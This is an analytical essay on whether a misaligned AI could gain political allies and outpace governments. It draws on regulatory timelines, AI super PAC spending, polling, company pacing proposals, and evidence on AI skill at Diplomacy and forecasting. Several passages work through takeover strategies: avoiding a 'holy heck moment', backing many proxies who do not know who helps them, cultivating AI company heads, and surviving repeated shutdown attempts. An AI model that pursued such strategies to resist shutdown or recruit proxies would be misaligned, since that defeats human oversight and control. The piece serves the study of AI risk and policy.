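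At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used existing EU privacy rules to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. The authority acted quickly, but its order applied to only one country and was easy for OpenAI to satisfy. A regulator would find it much harder to list the changes that would make a misaligned AI safe.

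The EU has also legislated quickly on one subject, AI-made fake nude images of real people. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announces a ban on AI that makes such images, in effect from 2 December 2026. Legislators put the ban into the same amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025, about 12 months before the ban's start date. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint, went from introduction to signature in 11 months.

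These laws had advantages that a law against a misaligned AI would probably lack. Victims could describe what had happened to them, nobody had to prove what goals the software had, and few politicians were willing to defend it.

Governments have also acted fast in emergencies. ABC News cites the American response to COVID-19 and the bank rescues of 2008, when presidents worked with their opponents in Congress. Both emergencies involved enormous visible losses. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, described the usual pattern: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." A patient AI would try to avoid causing such a moment, but an accident involving a different AI might cause one anyway, and people could use the resulting law against the patient AI.

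The Italian case suggests creating the power to act before it is needed, because an agency that can already order a suspension doesn't have to wait for a legislature. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* mentions one such proposal, a "kill switch" for AI that Representative Ted Lieu renewed after a series of alarming incidents in September 2026. A standing power could still fail if courts suspended the order, if the agency's head didn't want to use it, or if copies of the AI were running abroad.

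### How fast AI improved

No single measure of AI capability covers all the years since 2021. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best model's score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. At that same rate, the best score would rise by about 19 points during the 16-month postponement of the EU's first duties for high-risk AI systems.

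METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. People still run the process, but this is self-improvement in the broad sense on which the political argument depends. Outsiders cannot check the whole estimate because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up.

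Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had found no significant increase in the speed of its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually good results of one model to more computing power and investment.

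The two findings can both be right, because writing code is only part of research. If coding takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project takes only 18 percent less time. Anthropic may also have removed more of the other obstacles, and METR measured a narrower set of tasks. DeepMind's position may have changed too. The News International reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in late November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. He may have been describing new progress or describing the same progress more generously.

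### Comparing the two speeds

We can use the overtaking formula to work out which of these laws would have come too late. Suppose again that humans start 16 times stronger than the AI and that their defences double every 24 months. The last column below gives the doubling time of the AI's strength at which it would catch up just as each process ended. If the AI's strength doubled any faster, the law would come too late.

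| Government action | Months | AI's doubling time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order, from ChatGPT's release | 4 | 1.0 month |
| EU nudification ban, from the proposed amendment | 12 | 2.7 months |
| California's safety law, from the first bill | 20 | 4.1 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to force | 39 | 6.9 months |
| First EU high-risk duties, from proposal to new date | 79 | 10.8 months |

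In the main example, the AI doubles every 6 months and overtakes its opponents after 32 months. The first three actions would be in time, and the AI Act would be 7 months late. If AI research made the AI double every 3 months while defences grew as before, its opponents would have about 14 months. California's law would then also be late, and the EU's ban would arrive about two months early. If the research also doubled the growth rate of the defences, the opponents would have 16 months, the same length as the EU's delay to its first high-risk duties.

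The comparison understates government delay in one way, because it measures time from when someone proposes a law or releases a product. A misaligned AI could gain influence before anyone suspected it, and a law might take months to enforce. The comparison overstates the delay in another way, because people who already had a legal power and good evidence could act in days.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody can use the Epoch index to work out how fast AI power doubles. Its points measure how well models do on tests, so a model that scores 174 is not 3 percent more powerful than one that scores 169. Suppose every 14 points doubled an AI's strength in a conflict with people. At 14 points a year, its strength would double every 12 months and it would overtake them after 96 months. The test scores are equally consistent with a doubling every 7 points, in which case its strength would double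 every 6 months and it would overtake them after 32.

An AI's power also depends on things that tests don't measure. A very capable model that runs on an isolated computer controls less than an ordinary one that approves a bank's loans. An AI gains power when a government gives it access to a payment system and loses power when a court freezes its owner's accounts, even if its test score stays the same. The people trying to stop it can also use the newest models, so a new record on the index may strengthen both sides.

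### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors became major political donors in 2026. They gave mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't give the money to candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

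The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, which started with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

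Leading the Future and Public First fought their largest contest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on the safety of large AI models and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept an opponent out of Congress without gaining an ally there. Future candidates might still conclude that writing an AI law will bring an $8 million campaign against them.

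As the public turned against data centres, the networks became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to close general election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

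The cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spent about twice as much and used similar tactics, so including them gives a larger sample. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the day after the election. The side backed by the two industries lost nine of them. The industries spent $74.7 million on those nine races and $28.3 million on the three their side won.

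This is fairly good evidence that money could not easily overcome public hostility in 2026, but weaker evidence about what the donors got from Congress. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs spend fairly small amounts on races that their favoured candidates are sure to win, partly to reward loyalty. A representative from a safe seat has the same vote as one who barely won, and may be in Congress for decades. If an AI's allies wanted a third of one chamber to sustain vetoes, it would make sense for them to seek support from representatives in safe seats.

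The split between the two networks also suggests that AI companies may not all act as allies of a misaligned AI. According to the political argument, a company will protect the AI that earns its money, and Leading the Future's donors behaved much as this predicts. Anthropic also earns its money from AI, but it funded a campaign for stricter rules. Critics say strict rules would help Anthropic by burdening smaller competitors. Even if they are right, a company that profits from the rules has a reason to want them enforced, including against its rivals' models.

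### The alliance against the industry

Public opposition to AI companies crosses party lines. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* lists Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders among the people who endorsed a declaration of AI policy goals, including keeping humans in charge. Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed it. The signatories disagree on most other issues and distrust AI for different reasons.

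Some organisations now try to turn general distrust into concern about losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, has funded 30 projects that make videos and other material for the public. The planned budget is $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, less than a sixth of what the industry super PAC Leading the Future spent against Bores alone. The YouTube videos of ControlAI, a British group, had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one episode of the popular series SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million. The industry's super PACs call these campaigners "doomers" who would hold America back.

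Ruthenis predicted that a misaligned AI would have about half of American politicians on its side if it became a partisan issue. The record so far gives that prediction limited support. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security and jobs, and differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. But in September Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and an issue can become partisan quickly once a president takes a side. Merve Hickok, who leads a nonprofit that promotes fair and accountable AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money from the rival camps had already polarised policymakers.

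Voters acted against AI most directly in local ballots, rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 measures in November 2026, by Stan's count. An AI needs computing power, so a town that refuses a data centre does a little to limit AI's growth, whatever its residents think about misalignment. But the company can build in the next county or another country. Residents also give up very little, because the chatbot on their phones works just as well from a data centre 500 miles away. They would lose much more by voting to switch off the chatbot itself, so such a vote would be a much harder test of their opposition to AI.

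Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats by the time it published were enthusiastic about AI. This suggests that voters punished them for their views only if enthusiasm was less common among other House Republicans. They also ran in a bad year for their party, when voters cared about prices, corruption and Trump. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with influencing several important races. That is plausible, but the election results alone cannot show how many races it influenced.

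### Laws against AI personhood

A few American states have passed laws against one way an AI could gain power, before any AI has tried it. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 denied AI legal personhood, so an AI there cannot own property or sue in its own name. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AIs from marrying or serving as company directors. Legislators faced little resistance because no major company depended on AI personhood. Opponents of a dangerous technology can evidently win easily if they act before anyone profits from it.

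The laws do little against an AI that works through people, since an owner can set up a company, let the AI make every decision and sign whatever it drafts. They would also rule out the contracts and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose as a way to keep peace with capable AIs. A later legislature can repeal the laws, and by then an AI might have supporters lobbying for repeal.

### Companies ask for limits

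In September 2026, several AI companies asked to be slowed down. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, and warnings of human extinction had spread widely online. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

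The government was much less enthusiastic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied that Anthropic was at the frontier and could simply slow down. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. The week before, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacked it as a plan for sweeping government control over computing. By late October, lawmakers and White House officials saw the companies' leaders as a political liability, according to Curi's *Washington’s message to AI execs* (2026).

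A leaked draft of Anthropic's own bill then angered some of the strongest supporters of regulation. It would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Safety advocates said this threshold would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Such a threshold works best against a model that could help someone build a weapon. An AI that was gaining customers and friendly politicians might not appear to threaten 50 people until it was too late to block it.

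On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators inside their companies the same kind of access as employees. The fourth principle is a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the fifth is a broader power to pace development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or a release. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

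Even waits this short could greatly delay the point at which AI overtakes the defences against it. Suppose each generation of models takes 6 months to build and doubles an AI's strength, while defences double every 24 months. Without a wait, the AI would overtake the defences after 32 months. A 60-day wait would lengthen each generation to about 8 months and delay that point to 48 months. A 90-day wait would lengthen each generation to about 9 months and delay it to 58. The benefit would be smaller if researchers used older AI to keep improving the next model during the wait, which this rule might allow. It would also depend on every serious competitor obeying the rule.

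Other company leaders called for limits the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, and said companies should have to prove their safeguards before each further step. Brockman had helped fund the super PAC network that opposes strict rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

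These proposals met resistance. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that a large company with one family of models can afford to comply, but that the costs would crush businesses that build many small ones. VandeHei and Allen answer that small models carry risks too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

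*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the plan from the safety side. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, and that a company cannot race to build superintelligence without pushing others to race too. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that companies which obey it should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

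This dispute resembles the allies' dilemma. Each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone, so it asks for a rule that binds everyone. Amodei told Congress that only law can ensure that all of them comply. In the earlier example, the factions that gained from supporting the AI did not want to pass a law that penalised them. Here, some of the companies were publicly asking for such a law, which is a reason for more hope than the example suggests. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. But eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, and the companies were still building stronger models.

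### Hostility and growth

Polls suggest that a misaligned AI seeking allies in the United States would face a public already wary of AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A Gallup poll cited by Newsweek found that seven in ten respondents oppose an AI data centre in their own community.

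This is evidence against the claim that an AI could easily win over the public. A politician who defended a suspect system would give opponents a nickname to use, like the one that hurt Graham. An AI may also find it harder to recruit people who already expect to be manipulated. But people who dislike an industry don't always make stopping it a priority. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked human extinction lowest among its worries about AI, after jobs and relationships. An AI company could meet many of the public's other demands by paying for its own electricity or retraining workers, without changing its models.

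So far, hostility has not slowed the industry much. Some people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast still use it at work. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with more than 800 million for ChatGPT a year earlier. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, reported in November that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion.

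The political argument predicts this combination of public alarm, slow government and fast growth, but so do many other accounts. People kept buying cars after they learned about air pollution, for example, so a technology doesn't have to seek power to keep spreading despite known harms. Suppose growth like this had a 90 percent chance of happening if the political argument is right and a 70 percent chance if it is wrong. Seeing it would then raise the odds in favour of the argument by a factor of only about 1.3. The growth shows that AI can spread through a society that distrusts it, which is one condition the argument requires. It doesn't show that a government would fail to stop a particular system after finding good evidence against it, because no government has yet had to try.

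Voters' anger has also had very little time to affect federal law. The Congress elected in November 2026 will sit from January 2027 to January 2029. In the delay model's main example, those 24 months would be three-quarters of the time the AI's opponents have.

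## Evidence on strategic skill

An AI that joined a political fight like these would face people who have spent their careers in politics. People who expect the AI to win don't always say whom it would have to beat, even though some versions of the argument require far more skill than others.

### How much skill the argument needs

The most modest assumption is that the AI is a better strategist than any one politician. It has read every bill, remembers every vote and judges people as well as the best campaign manager. Institutions have always had to deal with people this capable, and they often beat them. A ministry has lawyers, economists and officials who remember earlier attempts at the same tactic. At this level, the AI probably couldn't outwit society, but it could still win through allies it gained by being useful. A firm that depends on it will lobby against a shutdown even if the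 AI is a poor strategist. This version of the argument relies almost entirely on the AI growing stronger during the dispute.

A bolder assumption is that the AI is better at strategy than a whole institution, such as a political party or a regulator. It could then predict which official will hesitate and which compromise will split its opponents. But some powers work regardless of who is cleverer. If a court orders the owner of a data centre to cut the electricity and the police enforce the order, the AI stops. To prevent that, it would need allies with legal powers of their own before the order came.

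The boldest assumption is that the AI is better at strategy than even institutions with AI helpers. If so, nearly all of the argument holds, because the institutions would be outmatched even with that help. But the AI would have this advantage only if it were more capable than the systems its opponents can use, or if something were wrong with those systems.

The AI might also have worse judgement than an experienced politician but work faster, know more and run many copies. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators. An AI with 10,000 copies could assign one to each of them and answer every draft bill within the hour, which no lobbying firm can do. However, legislators have limited time to read, and each extra copy raises the risk that one of them writes something that ends up in a newspaper. Such an AI would be most effective on questions that nobody else is following, whereas a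 proposal to shut it down would get much more attention.

A small advantage also matters more in some contests than in others. If two sides fight over 100 separate decisions and the AI's side has a 55 percent chance of winning each, it has about an 82 percent chance of winning most of them. To avoid a shutdown, however, the AI has to survive every serious attempt. If its opponents make one attempt a year and it has a 90 percent chance of surviving each, its chance of lasting ten years is only 35 percent. If it has a 99 percent chance of surviving each, its chance of lasting ten years is 90 percent. So an AI that is only slightly better than its opponents will probably lose eventually, unless its advantage keeps growing or they can rarely attempt a shutdown.

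### Why intelligence might not be enough

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), give the most detailed reasons for doubt. The two computer scientists accept for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform today's humans in many fields. But since future humans will have AI too, Barak and Edelman compare an AI that pursues long-term goals with humans who use AIs for short-term ones. Work on a short-term goal produces something people can judge on its merits, such as a program or a bridge design. A long-term goal, such as making a company dominant within ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence before trying it. In their view, humans would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful than all other AIs in several important fields.

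Barak and Edelman doubt this mainly because the world is too chaotic for very long plans. Complex weather models easily beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks in longer forecasts, until a rule of thumb does as well. The two expect the same in politics and business, where large numbers of people react to one another.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, economists about 1, heads of large companies 0.85 and members of parliament 0.7. The company heads nevertheless earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above average. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because medical schools, unlike political parties,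 select people by examination, so the scores partly reflect how people get these jobs. We also can't infer much from differences among Swedish men about a system far outside the human range.

Training is another obstacle. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds. If the reward comes only at the end and each step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, about 35 percent of ten-step attempts succeed, but only 0.5 percent of fifty-step attempts do. Elections also can't be replayed millions of times, as chess positions can. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful AIs on short tasks, which would do little to encourage long-term goals, though they concede that such goals could develop by accident.

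They also doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation, since being cleverer than a dog doesn't make it much easier to talk it out of a bone. But dog owners do get bones back, usually by offering a treat, which takes no great intelligence. This is closer to how an AI would gain allies by being useful.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think games such as chess are misleading examples, because speed seldom gives as much of an advantage elsewhere. In many real tasks, they expect that trained people are already close to the best possible performance and that chance causes most of the remaining errors. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They are mainly comparing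 AI with teams of people who have simple automated tools.

On his site Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the more practical objection that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, none of which a rogue AI would have at first. Replying to Karnofsky's account of a military build-up, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. It would need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. Building on a remote island would require ports and airports first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce rifles, but not enough heavy equipment to win a global war.

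This is a strong objection to the idea of a secret army but a weaker one to the political argument. An AI with powerful allies doesn't have to apply for permits, because its allies already own factories and employ people. A weapons company that uses the AI to design drones can do so openly. Lee accepts that humans would be in trouble if they put a hostile AI in charge of everything, and he proposes keeping weapons and other key infrastructure out of AI's control. The political argument explains why people might fail to do that.

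### Whether a small advantage could be enough

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay replied that an AI needs to find only one strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every possible strategy fails. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post, proposes one such strategy. An AI could pick a person who wants power and help them take over a country. Lenin and Hitler each took over a country without any AI. The post responds to a friend's view that power is like an efficient market, in which people notice new tricks and adapt to them. According to the post, that market has failed before, when a gifted politician rose during a crisis, and AI may well cause crises, for instance through unemployment. If success takes luck, the AI can back many people and drop those who fail.

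But backing many people also makes exposure more likely. Suppose each of 50 proxies has an independent 2 percent chance of succeeding and an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent, but the chance that at least one exposes the AI is 92 percent. The plan works much better if the proxies don't know who is helping them.

The post names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and are fond of their creations. Winning over one such person is much easier than winning over a country. Their company's models also write code that runs almost everywhere. But a company head has a board, colleagues and rivals who would notice odd decisions, and in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly asking for limits on their own products.

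The post's readers raised other doubts. One suggested that evolution has shaped humans to persuade one another far more than to do mathematics, so AI may have less room to surpass them at persuasion. Another pointed out that cult leaders also use drugs, social pressure and physical presence. A third imagined a likeable but not especially clever AI that brings together talented people, who then do the planning. But that reader also noted that the people who grow attached to chatbots are seldom the young engineers and security experts such a group would need.

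A chaotic world mainly hurts long, rigid plans. If a plan has ten steps and each depends on a prediction that is right 70 percent of the time, the whole plan works less than 3 percent of the time. Raising the accuracy to 80 percent increases that to only about 11 percent. An opportunist who can retry failed steps does much better. If each attempt takes a month, ten steps take on average about 14 months at 70 percent accuracy and 12.5 months at 80 percent. So an AI could make progress in a chaotic world by taking each chance as it came, much as the East India Company did in Bengal. But in this example its better foresight would save it less than two months. Money, allies and the ability to survive a failure, all of which humans can also have, would matter more.

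AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives a broader reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that present estimates of its limits no longer apply. But if that happens quickly, the AI may not need human allies, so this reply supports the general case for AI risk more than it supports the political argument.

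### Negotiation games

The board game Diplomacy resembles coalition politics more closely than chess does. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and negotiate in private before they move. Promises are not binding, so no player can be sure an ally will keep its word. In November 2022, Meta reported that its system Cicero had played 40 games anonymously in an online league and scored more than double the human average, according to SciTechDaily. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning system built for the game.

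Part of the bot's success may have come from tactics. In a discussion on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, one reader quoted an expert who ranked the bot among the five best players of Diplomacy without negotiation. Mowshowitz thought the fixed end date helped the bot, while the reader thought it hurt. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes a 200-game tournament of this version in which two AI agents played against 62 people. Both agents had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. An AI can evidently win at Diplomacy without being an exceptional talker.

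*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets any language model play the full game without special training. Larger models did best, and smaller ones played adequately. The results compare models with one another, so they don't show how well the models would play against people. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model that surpassed Cicero after training on 1.5 percent as much data, but only in the version of the game without negotiation.

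Negotiating style is weakly linked to success among human players. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used an AI to label messages from a large collection of online games. Players who discussed concrete moves gained more territory that game year, with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in results. Building rapport came next at 0.20. Models given only the tactics correctly predicted whether a player would gain territory about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Winners negotiated more than losers at every stage of the game, but players with good prospects may also attract more people who want to talk. Language models used a different mix of tactics from humans until further training made them more similar.

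*Cooperate to Compete* (2026), the most recent direct comparison, had humans and AI agents play a conquest game that combines negotiation with attacks, from the same 82 starting positions. Humans won 41.5 percent of the time, significantly more often than the standard AI agents. They talked to more of their opponents and promised support much less often, and there was less overlap between the opponents they negotiated with and those they attacked. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was similar to humans in which opponents it talked to and attacked. Humans kept about 65 percent of their agreements, much like the AI agents. Newer models may do better, but the agents in this game seem to have given away too much, which would be a disadvantage in politics.

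Models look stronger in simpler games. *M3-BENCH* (2026) scores players from 0 to 100 on their behaviour, reasoning and communication. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.1 scored 97 for behaviour and 95 for reasoning, compared with 91 and 86 for humans. Humans scored slightly higher for communication, at 93 to 90. GPT-5 pro, a version built for longer reasoning, scored 97 for reasoning but only 78 for communication. So a model can reason well about a game and still communicate poorly with a partner.

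All these games have fixed rules, and weak players get as many turns as strong ones. In politics, the players can change the rules, and one side may be able to switch the other off. As in the vending machine simulations, breaking a promise has few consequences once the game ends. Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing a machine, but a misaligned AI in a public dispute could not count on its opponents being unaware of what it was.

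### Forecasting

Forecasting tests are closer to real politics, because the questions are about actual elections, wars and laws. They also test one of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who gives 80 percent to an event that occurs scores 0.04.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 forecasting questions, and expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200. *AI forecasting in 2026* reported that by October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better, and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) had 0.081. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported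 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, which often need judgement about one-off events.

Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, points out that the superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024 and answered entirely different questions from the newer models. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which sells human superforecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer. But the criticism is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. Hatch adds that data are scarcest on geopolitics and the behaviour of institutions, and that no proper contest between AIs and superforecasters has taken place in those areas. Those are the subjects that matter most in a long political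 fight.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by giving both sides the same questions. Its professional forecasters are a different group from Good Judgment's. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten Metaculus professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals' lead statistically significant? |
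|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The two teams are now practically level, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup. Bots have made remarkable progress in a year, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do *much better* than trained people, and a tie is consistent with that. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) describes their predictions as already false or soon to be, but that is premature for the one about forecasting. AI models have also beaten elite debaters at changing opinions in a single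 conversation, but nobody in those trials had to act against their own interest at a cost of more than pennies. The political argument doesn't depend on persuading people to act against their own interest, because most of the allies it describes would be acting in what they take to be their own interest.

The forecasts also suggest that the AI's advantage lies in being faster and better informed, without being wiser. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Simply adding more bots doesn't seem to help much. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

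How much better forecasts could become is unclear. A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and others found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent on sports results and film earnings, which suggests that chance explains most of the rest. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, answers that sports leagues deliberately keep matches unpredictable, and that forecasters have already removed more uncertainty from geopolitical questions. It makes three rough estimates of the limit, based on past advances in forecasting and on how far chess programs have surpassed people. By these estimates, when a market gives an event an even chance and the event then happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 percent.

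If those estimates are right, the sceptics and their critics are both partly right. Nobody could foresee the course of a ten-year political fight, but an improvement of 4 to 12 points would be valuable to anyone choosing which races to fund or which official to approach, especially over thousands of such choices. An AI with this advantage would still lose often, and it would look like a well-run lobbying firm.

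A strategist also has to predict what will happen *if* someone acts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts think AIs have improved since then but are still behind the best people. Causal questions are even harder. Suppose safety bills usually pass when companies campaign against them. The campaigning may have helped the bills pass, or companies may campaign only when a bill is already likely to pass. An AI deciding whether to ask its owner to campaign needs to know which explanation is right. The institute is testing this kind of reasoning with the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

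Political change also seems harder to foresee than technical change. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a detailed forecast of the following five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up but his political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is one person's record, but it fits Barak and Edelman's argument.

### Running a business for months

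Barak and Edelman's imaginary contest between two firms comes closest to a real test of long-term strategy, and the nearest evidence comes from Andon Labs' simulated and real shops. GPT-6 Sol made a large profit over a simulated year, which required it to pursue one goal through hundreds of small decisions. That counts against the idea that systems built with present methods can't plan over the long term. But the models were compared only with each other, so the test doesn't show whether the profit was good by the standard of a human shopkeeper.

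A shop is also an easier environment for an AI agent than a parliament. The agent can check the shop's bank balance every day to see how it is doing, and customers don't organise to close the shop down. A campaign to block a law may look successful for three years and then fail in the final vote. Luna and Mona, the agents that ran a real shop and a real café, both made obvious mistakes even in the easier environment.

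A fair test would randomly assign similar shops to either AI managers or human managers with AI advisers, half to each, and run them all for three years. If the AI managers made no more money than the human managers, Barak and Edelman's position would be much stronger. If they made far more, it would be hard to maintain that intelligence brings little benefit over long periods. Neither result would show how the AI would cope with organised opposition.

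### AI advisers on the human side

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on humans having good AI help. They distinguish an AI adviser, which explains how each decision would improve something people can measure, from an AI chief executive, whose strategy people must follow without understanding it. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a cautious government could learn a lot from an adviser more capable than its own staff. Checking works well when the adviser traces payments or finds flaws in software, but less well when it recommends delaying a vote until spring, because nobody can check that advice before then.

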